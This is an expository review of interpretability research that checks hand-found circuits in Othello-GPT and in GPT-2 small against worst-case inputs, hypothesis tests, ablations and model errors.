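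Each layer could copy an unfinished version of the previous board and correct some of its errors, which would partly make up for the network having too few layers to replay the game. In one game, the network represented D3 as "yours" at position 19 before the attention heads of layer 1 acted, and as "mine" afterwards. The correction seems to have come from position 16, where the disc had last flipped.

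The student tested this on 64,000 games by reducing the residual stream to its average and three kinds of information about each cell: "mine", "yours" and "flipped". They then fed this reduced stream through the attention heads and read off the colours with the linear probes. For non-blank cells, the result agreed with the output of the real attention heads 81.8% of the time. Agreement was 76.8% when the student kept only the "flipped" information.

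The hypothesis disagrees with 18% of readings. With 64,000 games, the sampling error on that figure is at most about half a percentage point, so the shortfall is real. Agreement depended strongly on the layer, the position in the sequence, and whether the cell was on the rim of the board, and it reached 97% for some combinations. Anyone who inspected only those combinations would have thought the hypothesis almost complete. The student calls it a rough approximation of something more complicated.

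The same project has a measurement relevant to blank cells. The 2024 conjecture about cells filled three or more moves earlier holds only if the heads keep attending to distant moves in every game. The student reported that attention weights varied little over 200 games, with an average variance of 0.0007. But the square root of this is about 0.026, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 30 moves gives each only 0.033, so a typical weight could change by most of its own size from one game to the next. The average also covers all layers, while the conjecture is about layer 0.

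### Decision trees for thousands of neurons

Singh and colleagues found the rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. These questions cover whether a cell is mine, yours or blank, whether a player has just filled it, and whether it has just flipped.

They trained the trees on 6,000 games and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains. In layer 5, R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Training on more games would probably not have changed this result much. In a related experiment with trees that predicted only whether a neuron was on, increasing the training set from 6,000 to 30,000 games improved performance only a little on 500 test games.

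Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, several layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they replaced the same neurons with averages, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is a much better result than the student got for flipped discs, but in this test the trees learned their rules from the data, and every neuron without a good tree kept working normally.

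A more detailed experiment tested whether neurons respond to one particular pattern. For each of the 60 playable cells, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Both were three cells long and equally far from the centre of the board. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. In 500 test games, they found the positions where only one of the two patterns was present and zeroed every neuron whose tree responded to the target.

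| The move's probability fell below | Target, all 60 cells | Control, all 60 cells | Target, 48 outer cells | Control, 48 outer cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The percentages in the table are shares of the test positions. For the 48 outer cells, the ablation was ten times as likely to push the move below 1% of its original probability when the target pattern made that move legal. For all 60 cells, it was about four times as likely. Singh and colleagues left out the other 12 cells, which surround the centre, after seeing that the method worked poorly there, so the ratio for all 60 is the safer guide to how well the method works in general. They suggest that the 12 cells share more of their neurons.

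### Why the ablations only partly work

Even for the outer cells, the target move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions, partly because the network separates legal from illegal moves by a wide margin. A move's probability is roughly proportional to the exponential of its logit, so cutting the probability to 1% of its original value requires the logit to drop by about ln 100, or 4.6. The target's logit dropped by an average of 1.6 over all 60 cells.

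In one example, the ablation reduced the logit of D1 from 8.6 to 4.0, which cut its probability to around 1% of what it was. The illegal moves had logits of about 2.2, so D1 still ranked among the legal moves. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the ablation's effect. Across all 60 cells, accuracy fell only from 99.996% to 99.4% when the target pattern was present.

The trees also miss some relevant neurons. A pattern with three opposing discs involves five cells, and a tree with four questions can't check them all. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem in the ablation experiment by using only patterns with one opposing disc, but their trees still describe fewer than half the neurons in layer 5. The rest may contribute to the same moves in less regular ways.

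A second copy of the board inside the network is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues used 50,000 games to train a probe on the residual stream after layer 5, and it classified cells as mine, yours or blank with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left, which was 33% accurate, no better than guessing. The network seems to hold only one linear representation of the board at that layer, so any redundancy is probably in the components that write or read it.

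The student found one sign of this by accident. The last block of neurons normally receives everything the earlier layers have added to the stream, but the student gave it only the stream after layer 0 plus the output of the last layer's attention heads. Over 1,024 games, the top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% in the intact network. Most of what the network needs can evidently reach the last neurons through those heads alone.

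The conditions under which a neuron fires don't always reveal what it does. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose decision trees best matched "G2 has just flipped". Two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, as expected, while the other two did something else related to G2. Ablating all four would therefore test a mixture of functions.

### Smaller networks and smaller boards

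Some researchers have trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, which are easier to analyse. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. They broke its activations into sparse features, a large set of directions of which only a few are active at once. In one position, they traced how the network recognised that a disc had flipped. Three features from the first attention layer recorded three discs that lay in a line and had been played on consecutive moves, and the neurons of the next layer combined these features.

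He et al. say they traced particular inputs and do not claim a universal understanding of the network. They found many features with the same or nearly the same meaning, even though they trained their network without dropout. Dropout may therefore not be the only reason for redundancy in the larger Othello-GPT model.

*othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a network trained on 2 million random games on a 6 × 6 board. In follow-up work, its author found that the network needed only one layer of attention to compute which cells were blank, much as in the full-size model. Yet over 200 games, the head that wrote most strongly along the "blank" directions was in layer 2. It attended to the move that filled D5, or to the first move of the game if D5 was still empty, and wrote whether D5 was blank.

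The author couldn't explain why the network would compute this again two layers later. If Othello-GPT does something similar, ablating the right heads in layer 0 might affect some cells only temporarily.

The most thorough study of the small board is Zhang's (2026) master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Zhang trained a 6-layer network on 5.7 million games and split each layer's computation into sparse features. He then fitted decision trees to predict the features from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. In layer 0, the trees predicted 58.1% of the features he analysed with an F1 above 0.99. That share fell with each layer, to 1.8% in layer 5.

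This decline is a reason for caution in generalising from the blank-cell circuit, which lies in layer 0, because rules that describe early layers almost perfectly may be a poor guide to later ones. The pattern isn't the same in every study, though. Singh and colleagues found their best-described neurons in layers 5 and 6 of the larger network, but they fitted trees to neurons and used a looser threshold, so the percentages aren't comparable.

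Some rules with an F1 above 0.99 may also be much less reliable in ordinary play. For each feature, Zhang chose equal numbers of positions where it was on and where it was off, and the data used for scoring may have been balanced too. Suppose a feature is on in 1% of positions, and its rule applies to all of these but also to 1% of the others. The F1 would be 0.995 in a balanced sample but 0.67 in ordinary play, where about half of the positions that satisfy the rule would have the feature off.

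Many of the early features stay on while a certain cell is blank and switch off when a player fills it. When Zhang turned off one such feature throughout a game, the network almost stopped predicting a move at that cell, even when it was legal. Another experiment swapped two move detectors, so that the network received the signal for a different move from the one just played. The probability of moves that were legal only after the signaled move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of those legal only after the actual move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%.

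This is the best causal evidence so far that an Othello network uses move detectors of the kind described in 2024, although it comes from a different network. Zhang used a large dataset to describe his features, but all six interventions testing whether the network uses them come from a single game of 32 moves. He explains that large experiments are hard to set up because each feature is active in only a small share of games, and he leaves wider tests to future work.

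### Has anyone run the full check?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the whole blank-cell circuit in the original network across cells, move indices and held-out games. Tests of parts of it have found that the "blank" directions affect the predicted moves in many games and that the weights of the layer-0 heads fit the account for most cells. Nobody has reported ablating heads 0.2 and 0.3 to see whether the network still represents cells filled one and two moves earlier as filled. The conjecture about older moves, which covers most of the cases, also remains open.

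The A4 rule has had even less attention. Singh and colleagues mention it as background and don't retest it. The 2024 team reported that the rule doesn't hold when shifted to other places on the board, which limits its use as a template. That result doesn't settle whether the rule has counterparts at the three cells that match A4 by symmetry.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. They didn't test any circuit, but they concluded that all seven models learn the layout of the board. That conclusion supports an internal model of the board, although Zhang cites the paper as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on local rules of thumb.

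*MetaOthello* comes closest to a full check of an Othello circuit, though it studies a newly trained network and a different task. The network learned both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. The same moves can be legal in both games but leave different boards. Neither game ever empties a cell, so the "blank" directions were almost identical for the two, and a test of the blank-cell circuit could use both games.

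The researchers looked for the components that determine which game's rules the network applies, and found a path through two blocks of neurons and one attention head. When they repeated the search on 1,000 resampled sets of games, the same head ranked first every time. They then tested steering on sequences they hadn't used to set up the intervention. Steering the path in either direction moved the predictions towards the chosen game, while doing the same with another head from the same layer changed nothing.

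Ablating the path reduced the total probability that the network gave to legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964. But it raised the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who measured only the total for legal moves would have concluded that the circuit hardly mattered.

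## Hand-found language-model circuits on new and worst-case inputs

Larger tests of Othello-GPT mostly confirmed that the neurons and heads someone had noticed were real, but often showed that the rules written for them were incomplete. Researchers have also retested several hand-traced circuits in language models. These circuits began with better evidence than the Othello ones, because the people who found them ran interventions on whole sets of prompts and reported the average result. The later work therefore mainly tests whether a good average is enough to support a general claim about the circuit.

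### Three circuits

The best-known hand-found circuit in a language model is Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small. In their account, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" in three steps. Some attention heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) turn this into a signal to avoid "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

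In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced a circuit in the same model for "greater-than", the task of completing a range such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. This circuit includes MLPs as well as attention heads.

The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak also traced in 2023, consists of eight heads in a four-layer model without MLPs. A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function. If a function takes the parameters load, size, files and last, and its docstring has so far described load and size, the model should name files next.

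### The worst pairs out of a million

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from its full model. They used resample ablation, running the circuit on one prompt (the clean input) while every connection outside the circuit carried its value from another prompt (the corrupted input).

They measured the difference between the two outputs by the KL divergence,

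D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to word w. It is 0 when the two agree exactly. If the full model is certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

For each task, they tested a million mixed pairs, in which any clean input could go with any corrupted one, and a million matched pairs, which followed the original studies more closely. In a matched indirect-object pair, for example, both sentences have the same place and object, and only the names differ.

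| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, maximum | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, it gave the same top answer as the full model. Those pairs did poorly because a clean year such as 1694 leaves only five possible endings, while a corrupted year such as 1601 leaves 98, so the replacements pull the circuit towards a much wider range of answers. In the worst matched pairs, where the year must come after 1520, the model's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21, both of which are valid.

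The other two circuits failed on ordinary-looking inputs. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs for the docstring circuit shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", although the clean function had no such parameter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not statistically confirm a general explanation for the docstring failures.

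On the indirect-object task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit might become active in romantic contexts. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The dataset has only eight objects, and while six of the ten worst mixed pairs feature a kiss or a necklace, the other four feature a basketball. The ten pairs also reuse just six clean sentences, three of which are about a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces did especially badly, but so did some other objects, so it is safer to conclude only that the object matters.

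A defender of the circuit can object that the mixed pairs are harsher than the original test. In the worst pair, the clean input was "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The replacements for everything outside the circuit came from "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so they carried the wrong place and object as well as the wrong names. The circuit's top answer was "them", a natural ending for the second sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the place and object have no role in Wang and colleagues' account, so changing them shouldn't matter.

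In the matched pairs, the mean divergence for indirect objects drops from 5.15 to 0.59, so much of the divergence in the mixed pairs did come from changing the place and object. But in all ten of the bad matched pairs that the paper lists, the full model chose the right name and the circuit repeated the subject. For instance, after a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone, the model answered "Stephen" and the circuit answered "Jacob". Such cases are rare, since 99% of matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5.

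The docstring circuit had also passed an easier test in the original study. Heimersheim and Janiak ran the model on the corrupted input and copied in the circuit's activations from the clean one. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the clean input travel along connections outside the circuit.

### Five hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues present five tests that, unlike a list of worst cases, set explicit standards for how good a circuit has to be. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher assumes is true unless the data contradict it strongly enough. A circuit passes the first three tests if the data don't reject the null hypothesis, and the last two if they do.

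| Test | Null hypothesis | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model at the task on 40% to 60% of inputs | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's score is unrelated to its normal score | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality, for each connection | Removing it changes the score more than removing a random extra connection does, over 90% of the time | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
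| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Pass | Pass | Mixed |

The first three tests are strict, but some circuits pass them. Two circuits that researchers had built into tiny transformers passed all three. An induction circuit in a two-layer model passed the independence and minimality tests.

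The equivalence test may be too strict to be useful here. It counts how often the circuit beats the full model, but not by how much. The indirect-object circuit did better on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10% and the greater-than circuit on 7%. A circuit that is slightly worse on every input would fail just as clearly as a useless one. This may explain why the greater-than circuit did so badly on this test but so well on matched pairs.

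The failures on minimality are more informative about the circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in a simplified version of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of that circuit's connections mattered significantly more than random additions. The docstring result is therefore best treated as unresolved.

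The sufficiency test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model. For the docstring circuit, the reported comparison used random circuits 30% as large. In the partial necessity test, ablating the docstring circuit did more damage than ablating random connections from outside it, but not clearly more than ablating random circuits drawn from the whole model.

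The passes on partial necessity are also weaker than they look. Ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that ablation damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

The indirect-object account depends on only one name being repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts that break this condition. One such prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to". Both names now appear twice, so an algorithm that avoids repeated names should have no basis for choosing "Mary". In another variant, the indirect object appears three times.

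The circuit still chose the right name, and by a wider margin than the full model. Its faithfulness was 1.285 when the indirect object appeared twice and 2.586 when it appeared three times.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and called it "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. The circuit includes the heads that detect repetition, but only at S2. The test replaces their output at the second "Mary", which removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The difficulty that the prompt was supposed to create is therefore present in the full model but absent in the circuit.

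Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the new prompts. The new circuits reused every head from the original circuit and added only 10 or 20 connections. They take this as a sign that circuits are more flexible and general than people thought. That seems right for the heads, but a score of 2.586 is a poor match, so the original circuit doesn't explain how the full model handles these prompts.

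Later work supports this more limited reading. Few of the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for variants of this task transferred in both directions. Those circuits were sets of connections, so this could happen even if the variants shared most of their heads.

### Mistakes that the circuit doesn't make

A circuit should also make the same mistakes as the model it explains. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, which ranked the wrong name higher on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. When activations outside the hand-traced circuit were replaced with averages, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

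With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would have matched half of the model's errors. The circuit matched fewer because it usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one. Its faithfulness score was still 0.956 because the model errs on less than 1% of the prompts.

Models often make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance could then change the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank in several other tasks but persisted in the indirect-object task.

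The docstring model was wrong on about 35% of prompts. Its hand-traced circuit matched the model's answer on 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and on 35.8% of those the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because Hanna and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small's top answer was always right, so there were no errors to compare.

To find out what the indirect-object circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular positions. They chose 63 additions and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The additions raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. The original circuit reproduced 20.4% when it was biased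 towards the subject's name enough to cause the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

The added heads are also relevant to the kisses and necklaces. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been a snack. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

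The object affects which name the model chooses, partly by changing the signal to avoid the subject. This confirms the suspicion from 2024 that something outside the circuit responds to the object. The experiment can't show which property of the object matters, so it doesn't confirm that romance is involved.

### Backup heads and other models

Wang and colleagues also described some heads as backups that take over when the main name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. Instead of just removing a signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. For most components, the results were close to a straight line:

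contribution = b + γλ.

Suppose b = 1 and γ = −2. In normal operation the component contributes −1, so it works against the right answer. When a researcher removes the main signal, its contribution rises to +1. The component has followed the same rule throughout, but it looks like a backup that has just switched on. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough, then rise. One ablation can't distinguish the two, because it gives only one point besides normal operation.

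Most of the evidence comes from four other language models judging whether statements are true. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with a negative γ. This changes the account of what those heads do but not the list of heads. The same check would be worth running in Othello-GPT, where Nanda saw the last MLP layer apparently compensate for a patch.

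A circuit traced in GPT-2 small may not describe a similar model either. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each of six models. For each combination, they copied the heads' activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. GPT-2 small needed at least three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed two, though some of them needed three under a stricter pass mark. The difference could not be detected from accuracy, which was at least 98.9% for all six models.

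The important information can also be at different positions in different models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines two positions, the subject's second mention and the end of the prompt, in six models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing a small set of directions at the second mention reduced the score to 0.52, as expected from the hand-traced account. In the other five models, removing the equivalent directions at either position alone left the score between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing them at both positions reduced it to 0.55 or less. A researcher who assumed that those models worked like GPT-2 small and removed the directions at only one position could easily have missed half of the mechanism.

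### Which claims held up

| Claim | Outcome | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The greater-than circuit gives valid years | Survived | Its top answers were valid even in the worst pairs |
| The indirect-object heads help to choose the name | Survived | Circuits for new kinds of prompt reuse all of them |
| The indirect-object circuit behaves like GPT-2 small | Needs a narrower scope | It matches on average, but not on most of the model's errors |
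| Similar models use the same number of heads to carry the answer | Needs a narrower scope | It varies with the random seed |
| The choice of name doesn't depend on the object | Incomplete | Changing the object's signal corrects many errors |
| Backup heads wait for the main heads to fail | Incomplete | Seven heads already oppose the main signal |
| The docstring circuit accounts for the model's answers | Incomplete | It misses many right answers as well as most errors |

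The first claim held up partly because it is modest. The greater-than circuit still contains many connections it doesn't need, and the tests used only one sentence pattern. The claim about average behaviour is also secure when stated as an average. Asiaee needed only 357 tests to certify that 13 of the indirect-object heads recover at least 95% of the correct behaviour on average.

The heads that researchers named have held up better than the descriptions of what those heads do and when, which is much the same pattern as in Othello-GPT. In both cases, researchers learned most from inputs where the model didn't match the explanation.

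Nobody has yet compared the hand-traced Othello circuits with Othello-GPT's own mistakes. The network's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves, so the 3.8 million validation games should contain roughly 20,000 illegal predictions, enough for a comparison. Some of these may be moves on occupied cells. If the blank-cell circuit describes the network well, it should misclassify the same cells.
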